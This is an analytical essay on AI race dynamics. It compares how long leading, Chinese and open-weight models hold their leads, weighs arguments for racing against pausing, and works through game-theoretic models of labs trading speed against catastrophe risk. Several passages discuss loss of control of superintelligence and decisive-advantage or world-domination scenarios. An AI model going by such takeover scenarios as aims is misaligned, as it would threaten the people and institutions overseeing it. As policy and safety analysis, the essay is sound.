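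A company can stay in the lead longer than any one of its models. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026, and its own GPT-5.5 Pro overtook it seven weeks later. About seven weeks after that, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which scored almost the same as GPT-5.5 Pro (161.0 against 161.3). This suggests that the leading American companies are weeks apart, at least in the models they release.

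The gap between countries is larger. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has come from the United States, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of 4 to 14. More recently, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max scored 153.2 in May 2026, which Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached six months earlier. This comparison is rough because each score has a margin of error of several points. Both the seven-month average and the six-month gap fall within the AI Futures Project's estimate of four to eight months.

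Open-weight models matter because anyone can download and run them, so even the least careful developer can already use them. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 they have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. Four months may understate the lead, because GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are also about 8 points apart and OpenAI released them more than eight months apart. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities.

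| Lead | Approximate length |
|---|---|
| Median model's time at the top of the index | 7 weeks |
| Closed models over open-weight models, overall | 4 months |
| Closed models over open-weight models, cyber | 6–7 months |
| American models over Chinese models | 7 months |

A company with a seven-week lead can't delay long without losing it. OpenAI eventually cut its alignment training to three months, but even that would be long enough for a company with today's typical lead to lose first place, unless its rivals did similar work.

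A country can give up more time than a single company can. In Gan's 18-month takeoff, a year-long early pause loses 5.2 months. The average American lead over China would cover that loss, but a four-month lead would not. In a nine-month takeoff, the same pause loses 8.1 months, which is more than either lead. An American company that paused alone could not use the national lead, because its American rivals would overtake it first. American companies would have to slow down together, by agreement or because the government required it.

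All these leads are measured using released models, which may be a poor guide to the systems companies use internally. A company could have a much stronger model that it hasn't finished testing, and its rivals would have to guess how far ahead it was.

The uncertainty matters because the best choice can change within the range of current estimates. In the earlier example, with a six-month pause and a lost-control cost of 2.5, both sides race if the lead is four months, but the frontrunner pauses if it is eight. A government would want a much more precise estimate of its lead before deciding to pause alone. If it published that estimate, its rival would also learn how far behind it was, and could become more careful or more reckless.

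## What is lost if a less careful rival gets ahead

A country or company that gives up its lead to make AI safer may let a worse rival finish first. If that rival takes fewer precautions, the delay could make a catastrophe more likely. If it has worse aims, the result could be terrible even if its AI works as intended. People who favour racing see this as the largest drawback of slowing down for safety.

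### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays about the next decade of AI. The argument has four premises: the lead is small, winning the race is decisive, the rival is worse, and the danger is manageable.

Aschenbrenner thought the American lead was small because China was still competitive and American labs guarded their secrets badly. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he expected vastly superhuman AI about a year after AGI, and thought it would speed up every field of science and technology enough to give its owner a decisive military advantage. If China built such AI first, it might be able to set up a stable, worldwide totalitarian regime.

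In chapter summaries reposted in BMann Consulting's *Situational Awareness*, he describes controlling AI much smarter than people as an unsolved but solvable problem, and warns that failure could easily be catastrophic.

The argument depends on all four premises. With a ten-year lead, the United States could take almost any precaution and still be first. If winning isn't decisive, whoever comes second can catch up. If the rival is just as careful and has equally good aims, the world loses nothing if the United States comes second. And if nobody can control the technology, it hardly matters who builds it first.

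Aschenbrenner also argued that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it for extra alignment work once AI was rapidly improving itself. But a small lead leaves little time for that work, so this plan works only if racing makes the lead bigger.

Others have made parts of the same case. The venture capital firm a16z called Chinese dominance the single greatest risk of AI. In 2024 an advisory commission to the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and the US government's 2025 AI Action Plan called it imperative that the United States and its allies win the race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes more recent examples from President Trump, who declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who called for measures that speed up American innovation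 and slow geopolitical rivals.

Someone can believe that winning the AI race matters enormously and still want everyone to go slower. For example, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in October 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". According to the think tank IFP, he has since suggested that he would support managing the pace of AI development.

### Whether winning is decisive

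Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for an actor to achieve "complete world domination". An actor could have that advantage without using it, or could try to use it and fail.

In an essay that AI Impacts republished in September 2019, Kokotajlo argued that even a slow takeoff could produce such an advantage. He supposed that AI would change the world like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times as fast. He thought a country 30 years ahead of everyone else during the Industrial Revolution could have conquered the world. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within about ten years. If progress is 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough.

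He thought a lab could build up such a lead by keeping its discoveries secret. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to make its first bomb.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo explained a serious mistake he had later found in his argument. He had confused a lead in secret ideas with a lead in time. If a lab has 100 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 100 ideas a year, the lab is a year ahead. If the rival then gains ideas ten times as fast, the same 100 ideas put the lab only about five weeks ahead, and it needs 1,000 secret ideas to stay a year ahead. It will struggle to find that many if nine tenths of its progress comes from public research that the rival can also read.

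If every lab keeps all its ideas secret, the lead in time doesn't shrink, because the laggard follows the same path a fixed number of months later. Spies and leaks might also fail to keep up with faster research, which would help the leader. Kokotajlo still believes the necessary lead gets shorter as progress speeds up. He suggests a company doing 30 percent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage. But he now thinks such an advantage becomes less likely the more widely research is shared.

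The average American lead over China is seven months, which is within Kokotajlo's range of 0.3 to 3 years, but a typical model spends only seven weeks at the top of the Epoch index, which is shorter than that range. Christiano similarly finds it plausible that a major country could get far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubts that a company could. Kokotajlo replies that a company wouldn't have to fight its government if AI-assisted lobbying and activism gave the company control of it.

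A country might also come to dominate without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) tentatively examines whether the leader in AI could grow until its economy is far larger than all the others combined.

Suppose a country produces a quarter of the world's output and grows by 30 percent a year, while everyone else grows by 3 percent. It would produce half of the world's output after about five years and 90 percent after about 14. If the others reach the same growth rate seven months after the leader, its share stops rising at 28 percent. To reach one half in seven months, its output would have to grow nearly sevenfold a year. A short lead can therefore be decisive through economic growth only if that growth is extraordinarily fast or the others never match it.

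Forethought leaves out whether other countries would use force to stop the leader. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think they probably would. If one country pulls ahead gradually, its rivals can see it coming and have time to steal the technology, threaten the project or attack it. Katzke and Futerman therefore expect a decisive advantage only from a very sudden leap in capability.

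*Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, gives further reasons for doubt. Very advanced AI might easily defeat a country with today's systems but not one whose AI is only slightly behind. The leader might also need time to build many weapons. Its rivals can often copy a model's abilities by training on its answers, or steal the model itself. On a five-level scale of security, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum place AI companies at about level two or three, while protection against a determined, well-funded state requires level five.

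A very fast takeoff could still give one actor a decisive advantage by turning a lead of a few months into an enormous gap in capability. But the actor gains that advantage only if it stays in control of its AI, and control is hardest when AI improves that quickly.

### Why critics think racing backfires

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and ask how China should react to an American project. If Chinese leaders also believe in that advantage, they would see the project as a threat to their country's survival. They might attack data centres or chip factories with cyberweapons or conventional missiles, hoping to keep the conflict limited. In one war game about an AI race, players who fell behind regularly turned to direct military conflict.

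The United States could avoid provoking an attack if China didn't understand what was at stake, but then the United States would have little reason to race. It could try to hide the project, but the energy use, supply chains and movements of researchers would be hard to conceal. China might also choose not to attack because it expected to win. In that case the race would be so close that the United States would have no lead to give up for safety.

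Espionage creates a similar problem. If China can steal American research, the American project also speeds up China's. If it can't, China has more reason to attack.

Critics of racing disagree about the risk of war. Rendall and colleagues note that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that attacking a nuclear power over seemingly harmless research would be extremely dangerous. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis to prevent a dangerous shift in the balance of power.

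Racing also makes AI's technical risks harder to manage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that much safety research aims to detect when a system is becoming dangerous. Such a warning is of little use to a developer that can't stop without falling behind in the race. Faster progress also leaves less time for safety research. Even a perfect solution to alignment would not prevent a war over AI or the misuse of the power it gives.

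The table shows how these arguments change the choice between racing and holding back. The first three columns of numbers come from *Against racing to AGI* and the last from Katzke and Futerman. A higher number means a better outcome for the country making the choice, and only the order within each column matters.

| Outcome | Case for racing | Racing is more dangerous | Winning may also not be decisive | Katzke and Futerman |
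|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Only this country races | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first two columns, a country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing no longer dominates once winning may not be decisive. But by their numbers, a country loses nothing by racing if its rival holds back and gains if its rival races, so it should still race if it has any doubt that the rival will hold back.

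Their case for restraint therefore also depends on the claim that racing makes a country's rival more likely to race. If we take the third column literally, holding back is better when it cuts the rival's chance of racing by more than a third, for example from 90 percent to below 60.

In Katzke and Futerman's version, racing alone is much worse than mutual restraint, because the race could lead to war, loss of control or the end of democracy at home. Each country then wants to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same, a situation they call a trust dilemma. On their numbers, a country would do better to hold back unless its rival was at least 89 percent likely to race. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether a country that wins alone would be better or worse off than if nobody had raced.

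It also matters whether China is already racing. Rendall and colleagues find that China doesn't obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They add that the American government isn't consistently racing either, since it has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips. Public behaviour can't rule out a secret Chinese project, but Katzke and Futerman doubt that an American one could be hidden, and their doubts apply to China too.

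If China isn't racing, American talk of a race could persuade it to start. *Against Aschenbrenner* criticizes *Situational Awareness* for this, arguing that its national security language makes the dangerous world it describes more likely.

Some of these criticisms come from the same people, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between separate groups would be. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung wrote both *Against racing to AGI* and the later paper with Rendall, and Dung also worked on the paper by Roussel and colleagues.

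### How likely the rival must be to win

Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a country could decide to race. In their example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States does not. American leaders consider Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction, so they accept the 10 percent risk and build it.

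Holding back becomes the better choice if American restraint reduces the chance of China going ahead to below 10 percent, or if American leaders consider Chinese dominance only a third as bad as extinction. In the second case, if China would also face a 10 percent chance of losing control, the 20 percent chance of a Chinese project is equivalent to about an 8 percent chance of extinction.

We can add a rival to Gan's 12-month pause in the same way. With no rival, the pause was clearly worthwhile at a full-speed risk of 75 percent and barely worthwhile at 5 percent. Now suppose that racing guarantees victory, while pausing gives the rival a probability q of overtaking. If the rival's victory is worth nothing, the pause is worthwhile when

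(1 − q) × 0.97 × chance of survival after the pause > chance of survival at full speed

The factor of 0.97 accounts for the value lost by waiting a year. If the risk at full speed is 75 percent, the pause raises the chance of survival from 25 to 60 percent, so it is worthwhile if q is below about 57 percent.

The next table gives the highest acceptable q for other cases. In the last two columns, a safe victory by the rival is worth some fraction of a safe victory by the leader, and the rival runs the full-speed risk. We calculated these limits from Gan's inputs, and they do not appear in his papers.

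| Full-speed risk | Rival's safe victory is worth nothing | It is worth half as much | It is worth 90% as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 57% | 73% | 93% |
| 25% | 14% | 25% | 62% |
| 10% | 3.6% | 6.9% | 27% |
| 5% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 2.3% |

People have disagreed before about how much risk to accept to prevent a rival's victory. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" implied that losing to the Soviet Union was worse than risking nuclear war. But when scientists considered whether the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

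A rival can also be worse than the leader only because it is less careful. Suppose the rival's aims are just as good, but it would run a 50 percent risk where the leader would run 25 percent at full speed. The leader should then pause if q, the chance that the rival overtakes, is below about 33 percent. If the rival's risk were no higher than the leader's at full speed, the pause would be worthwhile however likely the rival was to overtake.

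For a rough estimate of q, suppose all American labs pause together while China continues at full speed. In Gan's 18-month takeoff, a one-year pause at the start delays the finish by 5.2 months. If the American lead is equally likely to be anywhere between four and eight months, China overtakes 30 percent of the time. If the risk at full speed is 75 percent, pausing is better even if a Chinese victory is worth nothing. If the risk is 25 percent, pausing is better only if a safe Chinese victory is worth at least about 62 percent as much as an American one.

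These limits are too strict because racing doesn't guarantee victory. If the leader would lose 20 percent of the time even at full speed, the limit in the 25 percent row rises from 14 to 31 percent when a rival's victory is worth nothing. The leader should therefore count only the chance of losing that the pause adds, which in this case can be up to 11 percentage points.

A government can also reduce q by slowing its rival instead of hurrying its own labs. IFP recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft, and action against rivals that copy American models by training on their answers. It wants to use the extra time to manage the risks of AI that automates AI research, and also recommends working with China on guidelines and ways to verify compliance. Slowing the rival could make it easier to pause without making American AI more dangerous.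 But China might see the controls as proof that it is in a race, and speed up.

### Disagreements about danger and about the rival

If the risk at full speed is 75 percent, the pause is worthwhile unless the leader is more likely than not to lose its place. If the risk is 5 percent, even a small chance of being overtaken is usually enough to rule out a pause. Two people who hold these estimates disagree about the danger, and to resolve that they would need evidence about how hard alignment is and how much a year of safety research reduces the risk.

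When the risk is around 25 percent, people who agree about the danger can still reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about how close the rival is, how careful it would be and what it would do if it won. Aschenbrenner treats China's ambition as a reason to race, while his critics think American choices could still influence that ambition.

The more powerful the first superintelligence is, the more decisive winning would be, and the more a country would lose if a hostile rival controlled it. A more powerful system could also do more damage if nobody controlled it, so anyone who raises their estimate of what the winner gains should also raise their estimate of what an uncontrolled system could destroy.

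## How the number of competitors changes each one's choice

The leading American companies are only weeks apart, and each decides for itself how fast to go, though people arguing about a race with China usually treat the United States as a single competitor. Gan uses his takeoff model to work out how fast such companies would go if nobody could set a speed for all of them.

### What a month's head start is worth

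Gan imagines several identical labs. Each chooses once, for the whole takeoff, what share of its computing power to put into capability research. Safety research always gets 5 percent, and the rest goes to serving customers. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all of them. Otherwise, every lab keeps its basic business, and the lab that wins commercial leadership also gets a prize.

In the main example there are three labs, and the prize is worth three times one lab's basic business. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating any given rival by about 1.08, so a lab that arrives a year before both rivals wins 55 percent of the time instead of a third.

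Suppose the three labs are level and one of them considers taking a month longer. It would lose in two ways:

- It gets its payoff a month later, which costs 0.25 percent.
- Its chance of winning falls by about 1.7 percentage points. If its basic business is worth 1, the prize is worth 3, and a one-in-three chance of the prize brings its expected payoff to 2. Losing 1.7 percentage points of a prize worth 3 costs 0.05, or 2.5 percent of that payoff.

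Waiting a month therefore lowers the lab's expected payoff by 2.75 percent but makes its own work safer. The value of a month is the hazard that disappears if all three labs take the extra month, and one lab waiting alone removes only a third of that. The lab therefore waits only if a third of the value of a month is at least 2.75 percent, so the full value must be at least 8.3 percent.

For N labs, the same steps give the condition

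value of a month ≥ N × r + k × (N − 1) × p

where r is the monthly discount rate, k is the sensitivity of the contest to a head start (0.075 per month) and p is the prize's share of the industry's total value (one half).

Under a common rule, all the labs wait together and no lab's odds change, so the value of a month only has to exceed r, which is 0.25 percent.

The value of a month falls as labs slow down. Racing labs stop slowing when that value falls to 8.3 percent. At that point they use half their computing power for research, the share Gan assumed at the outset. Under a common rule, they would keep slowing until research used only 0.06 percent of their computing power.

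Competition for the prize and the shared danger reinforce each other, because a lab that ignores two thirds of the harm in effect gives the prize three times as much weight as a lab that counts all of it. If speed didn't affect who won the prize, labs would put 0.33 percent of their computing power into research and the risk of catastrophe would be 12 percent. If they still competed for the prize but counted all the harm their research did to the industry, they would put in 3.1 percent and the risk would be 33 percent.

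It is therefore hard to say how much of the danger comes from the contest. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule, but removing it when labs already count all the harm they cause closes only 39 percent of the original gap.

### From one lab to four

| Labs | Value of a month needed before a lab waits | Computing power in research | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
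|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The first row also describes any number of labs under a common rule. Most of the increase in risk comes from the second lab, which adds 47 percentage points. The third adds 22 and the fourth adds 6. A fifth adds nothing, because the labs already put all but the 5 percent for safety into research.

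On these numbers, merging four labs into three would help only a little, and merging them into one would help far more. A government could also try to make coming first less important. If a head start counted for half as much, three labs would use 8 percent of their computing power for research and the risk would be 49 percent, slightly lower than with two labs and a head start at its original value.

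The 95 percent figure is probably too high for a real company. Labs in the model lose nothing by turning away customers during the takeoff, because Gan counts only what they have at the end. A real lab needs revenue to pay for its chips.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that more teams meant more risk, but because the frontrunner's lead was smaller in their model. The labs in Gan's model are always level, so his result comes entirely from the incentives.

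### When every lab adds its own danger

The table relies on the assumption that four labs working at a given pace create no more total danger than three. Gan assumes this to isolate the effect on each lab's choice, but a fourth lab training its own dangerous systems would probably add some danger.

He therefore also considers labs that each add a fixed amount of hazard, one third of the total in the three-lab case. Adding a lab then no longer reduces the share of the harm that each lab takes into account. A month's head start raises a lab's chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points with three labs, but only 1.2 with five. The incentive to race is therefore strongest with three labs and weaker with more.

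The figures below follow from Gan's equations but do not appear in his paper.

| Labs | Computing power in research | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34% | 56% |
| 3 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 44% | 83% |
| 5 | 34% | 87% |

When five labs compete instead of two, each lab does no more research, but the overall risk is much higher because more labs are doing dangerous work. A regulator that tracked only how hard each lab was racing could conclude that the situation had improved when it had become worse.

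### When one lab slows down alone

Suppose one of the three labs cuts its research to 0.06 percent, the share that a common rule would set. Its rivals cut back too, but only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. That drop is 27 percent of the reduction that a common rule would achieve.

Most of that reduction comes from the cautious lab's own work. If its rivals had stayed at 50 percent, the risk would still have fallen to about 61 percent. The rivals slow down because the cautious lab now arrives about four years after them, so each faces one serious competitor instead of two.

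Milder restraint achieves a similar fraction of the possible benefit:

| Restrained lab's research | Rivals' research | Risk if one lab slows | Risk if all three do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

Under Gan's payoff formula, a lab that alone cuts its research to 0.06 percent loses about a fifth of its expected payoff, because its chance of winning the prize falls from one third to about 1 percent. Each rival's expected payoff more than doubles, since it is more likely to survive and more likely to win. If all three labs slowed down together, each would have more than three times its original payoff.

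When one lab holds back, its rivals may slow down or speed up. Their chance of winning rises, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe, but an extra month of head start also improves their chances by more than before. With three labs, slight restraint by one makes the others slow down if the prize is worth more than three times a lab's basic business, and speed up if it is worth less. In Gan's main example, the prize is worth exactly three times the basic business, so slight restraint leaves the rivals' speed unchanged.

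His labs also can't change their minds during the takeoff. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by contrast, two firms choose their speed at every moment, so each can react to the other.

### Why safety spending makes labs race faster

Requiring labs to put more of their computing power into safety reduces the risk, but the labs offset part of the reduction by also putting more into research. In Gan's racing equilibrium, when the required safety share rises from 5 to 25 percent, the labs raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent, and the risk falls only to 53.6 percent. If they all kept research at 50 percent, the risk under his equations would be about 46 percent.

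When safety researchers learn more each month, labs speed up because safer systems make delay less valuable. Another month of waiting would remove less danger, while the prize for arriving early is as large as before. Labs that were only just willing to wait at the old level of danger are therefore no longer willing.

More productive safety research has the same effect. If each month of research produced 25 percent more safety knowledge, the risk at the original speed would fall from 75 to 63 percent. The labs would respond by raising research to 61 percent, which would raise the risk to 66 percent. At higher productivity, faster racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the safety gain.

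A single decision-maker also speeds up when safety improves, but starts from a much slower pace. A common rule would leave a risk of 4.1 percent with the 25 percent safety requirement. For the same reason, Gan expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary September 2026 agreement on safety controls and audits, to reduce risk somewhat without slowing the race.

Labs may speed up less in practice than they do in the model. With 25 percent of their computing power going to safety and 75 percent to research, they have none left for customers, and few companies could sustain that for long.

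### If every lab published its findings

Gan finds that if each lab published its capability findings immediately, which he calls open source in its ideal form, labs would slow down to the speed a common rule would set. They would all work from the same discoveries and reach each new level of capability on the same day.

A lab that did more research would speed up its rivals as much as itself, so it couldn't improve its chance of winning the prize. The extra research would also make every lab's systems more dangerous. Each lab would therefore weigh the full increase in danger against the small benefit of getting its payoff sooner, just as someone setting a common rule would. In the three-lab example, the average share of computing power used for research falls to 0.06 percent.

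If a lab released a finished model six months after making its discoveries, instead of publishing findings as they appeared, it would keep a six-month head start and much of its reason to race. It could also keep its best research private. Each lab would gain by withholding discoveries while its rivals published theirs, so somebody would have to check that every lab was publishing everything. A secret idea may be harder to detect than a large training run.

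Foreign labs, which Gan leaves out, could read the findings too. An American government worried about its lead over China would give away much of that lead if they were published. Publication could also help careless developers that had been too far behind to matter. The result is more useful for explaining why labs race than as a policy, because it identifies the two things that would have to change, the advantage from being first and the harm that each lab can ignore.

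Requiring labs to report how much computing power they use for safety wouldn't have this effect, since the reports would reveal no capability findings and would leave the head start in place.

### If the danger is lower

All these results assume that racing at full speed carries a 75 percent risk. When Gan repeats the calculation with a 25 percent risk, a common rule still cuts the risk to 3.8 percent, but the gap between racing and a common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. A racing lab then accepts a month's delay if the delay reduces cumulative hazard by at least 1.7 percent. This is about seven times the reduction required under a common rule, compared with 33 times when the risk from racing is 75 percent.

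The contest also accounts for less of the gap in risk, an average of 44 percent compared with 65 percent in the more dangerous case. Removing it first closes 69 percent of the gap, and removing it second closes 20 percent. The harm that labs ignore therefore accounts for more of the gap than the contest does.

Part of this change comes from how Gan sets up the comparison. He weakens the contest until labs again choose to put 50 percent of their computing power into research. By his formula, a year's head start then multiplies a lab's odds by only about 1.12, compared with 2.5 in the main example. If the contest kept its original strength, labs would put the maximum 95 percent of their computing power into research, and the risk would be about 29 percent. Lower danger makes each month of delay less valuable, so labs facing the same prize would race harder.

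If the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent, labs would put more than half their computing power into research even if they weren't competing. With three labs, impatience and the harm each one ignores are enough to make a lab refuse any month of delay worth less than 0.75 percent, and at a 10 percent risk a month is worth only 0.63 percent. A common rule would still slow the labs down, because 0.63 percent is well above the 0.25 percent threshold that would apply under such a rule. But at the 5 to 10 percent risk that researchers typically give in surveys, a policy that only made the prize less important would not bring research below half of the labs' computing power.

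### Racing at an expected loss

Gan's model holds each lab's safety spending fixed and gives every newcomer its own computing power. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead lets firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In this model, when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, a larger part of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

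In both models, more competitors mean more danger, but for different reasons. Labs in Gan's model take computing power away from customers to go faster, while firms in the other model take resources away from safety, and real companies could do both.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that firms expect to gain from achieving AGI only up to a critical market size, beyond which they expect to lose but race anyway. Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would affect firms whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins" (University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy, 2026).

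Suppose five equal firms are racing to build AGI. A firm gains 1 if it wins safely, and every firm loses 1 if there is a catastrophe. If the risk of catastrophe is 40 percent, each firm has a 12 percent chance of a safe win and expects to lose 0.28, so it would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if dropping out only lowers the risk to 38 percent, a firm that leaves expects to lose 0.38, so it stays in the race. A chief executive can therefore warn sincerely about AI while spending billions to build it, and may welcome regulation that holds back every company.

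The critical size also determines whether extra resources can make AGI safer. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because they use some of the extra resources for safety. Above the critical size, the effect on safety reverses. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce risk when there are many firms and increase it when there are few. Dziuda suggests that governments could limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

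Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful than Gan about one firm acting alone. They find that if a firm credibly commits to going more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. In Gan's example, the rivals respond only a little, and the cautious lab ends up worse off. A company considering such a commitment would need to know how much its future depends on coming first.

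### When the size of the disaster stops mattering

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a greater shared danger may give competitors no reason to slow down, whereas in the models discussed so far it gives them at least some.

He considers two players that can each deploy AGI. Suppose, for illustration, that deployment costs 10, the AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and a failure would cost each player 1,000. Each player's expected loss from failure is then 200. A player that deploys first expects 0.8 times the value of AGI, minus that 200 and the deployment cost of 10. A player that lets its rival go first gets none of the value and still expects to lose 200.

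The 200 is on both sides of the comparison, so it cancels out, and deploying first is better whenever AGI is worth more than 12.5. But the player that deploys expects to gain overall only if AGI is worth more than 262.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", because players deploy there even though they expect to lose by it. If a failure meant losing 2,000 instead of 1,000, the top of the range would rise to 512.5 and the bottom would stay at 12.5, so a worse disaster would enlarge the region without deterring anyone.

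A player that considers itself more careful than its rival has even more reason to hurry. If it thinks the rival's AGI would have only a 70 percent chance of being safe, letting the rival go first would mean an expected loss of 300. It would then prefer to deploy even an AGI with no economic value, so the player that worries most about catastrophe could be the first to deploy.

The cancellation depends on each player being certain that its rival will deploy if it doesn't. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the rival will also wait, leaving things as they are. The expected loss from waiting then falls from 200 to 180, so a player deploys only if AGI is worth more than 37.5, three times the original threshold. This new threshold also rises with the severity of a disaster, so the danger again deters the players, at least a little.

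Tan's result therefore applies better to the last days of a race than to the years before. He points out that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) studied players that had not yet started racing, and found that restraint could last if the harm from misaligned AGI was greater than the advantage of being first. Tan also expects that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. But such a disaster could help if it convinced each player that the other had become more willing to wait.

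Tan proposes two ways to close the region. The first is to make each player set aside money before deployment and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. For the players' choices to match what is best for both, the amount would have to be twice what each would lose from a failure. Tan accepts that this is impossible for a disaster that could end humanity. The second is for the winner to share the prize. In the example above, the loser would have to receive about 49 percent of it, so a small donation from the winner's profits would do little.

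Tan argues that the cancellation would also happen with more than two players, but he doesn't model that case. If he is right, adding competitors would not change the choice to deploy, though each would suffer from a failure.

### Why more competitors might be more careful

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reached a different conclusion about the number of competitors than *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, which Polborn later co-wrote. In the earlier paper, each player decides how far to loosen the restrictions on their technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful and improve the player's chance of winning, but if anyone goes beyond some unknown limit, everyone suffers a catastrophe.

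The risk depends only on the player with the loosest restrictions. A player with tighter ones makes no one safer and only reduces its own chance of winning, so it loosens them until they match the others'. All players therefore end up equally reckless, at a level set by the player that most wants to win.

Two competitors are the worst case if nobody values winning more than they fear catastrophe. In a larger field, a slightly more powerful system is less likely to beat all the others, so each player gains less by taking an extra risk. But a catastrophe is still nearly as bad for each player, because its own loss doesn't shrink when more players suffer the same loss.

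The next table applies Polborn's formula to an example in which the benefit of winning is a tenth of the harm from a catastrophe, and small differences in power strongly affect who wins. The two models can be compared on the direction in which risk changes, but not on its level.

| Competitors | Gan: each lab adds a fixed hazard | Polborn: the least restrained player sets the risk |
|---|---|---|
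| 2 | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 75% | 39% |
| 4 | 83% | 35% |
| 5 | 87% | 32% |

Polborn's figures are for the safest stable outcome. It is also stable for everyone to be completely reckless, because no player can reduce the risk by becoming careful alone.

The disagreement is mainly about where the danger comes from. If the main question is whether systems above a certain capability level can be controlled, five labs that stay below that level are no more dangerous than two, and Polborn's assumption is reasonable. If every large training run has its own chance of going wrong, or if each lab could make a different mistake, the dangers add up as in Gan's model. AI probably involves both kinds of danger, and neither paper estimates how much each contributes.

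Even in Polborn's model, another competitor can raise the risk if it is much keener to win than the existing ones. With three competitors, the risk is 39 percent. If a fourth joins and values winning twice as much as they do, the others loosen their restrictions to match it, and the risk rises to 52 percent.

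## When rivals hold back together

A lab that slows down alone loses time and falls behind its rivals, but if all the labs slow down equally, it loses only time.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) compares the two cases for a pair of countries. In its model, the follower starts six months behind the leader and gains safety knowledge half as fast. At first, 81 percent of the follower's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, but this help fades as the gap closes. If the leader stops completely, the follower therefore needs 12 months to catch up, not six.

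If both countries race, the risk of catastrophe is 80 percent. The table shows the risk if they pause and continue their safety research.

| Length of pause | Leader pauses alone | Both pause |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 29% | 27% |
| 24 months | Follower overtakes | 7% |
| 36 months | Follower overtakes | 2.3% |

A one-year joint pause is hardly safer than one by the leader alone, but a joint pause can last longer.

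These figures assume that the danger ends for everyone once one country completes the takeoff, perhaps because it can then stop its rival's AI from doing harm. If the follower carries on and remains dangerous, a joint 24-month pause still leaves a 79 percent risk. The countries would therefore also have to agree on what happens after the pause.

### Two firms and a safety threshold

Companies might hold back even without an agreement. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026), Fudenberg and Koh work out when this would be in the companies' interest.

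Two firms each choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, the level of capability that people know how to handle, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger until either firm goes above the threshold, at which point both face the risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

A firm's own progress at full speed makes its profit grow at a rate a, and its rival's progress reduces that growth by b. Suppose that a is 0.5 a year, b is 0.3 and g is 0.5. If both firms race, their profits grow by 20 percent a year. If both move at half speed, keeping level with the threshold, their profits grow by 10 percent a year without any danger. Racing gains them 10 percentage points of growth, so it is a bad bargain for both if the hazard is above 10 percent a year. With a constant hazard above the threshold, joint pacing pays each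 firm at least as much as joint racing when

hazard ≥ (1 − g) × (a − b)

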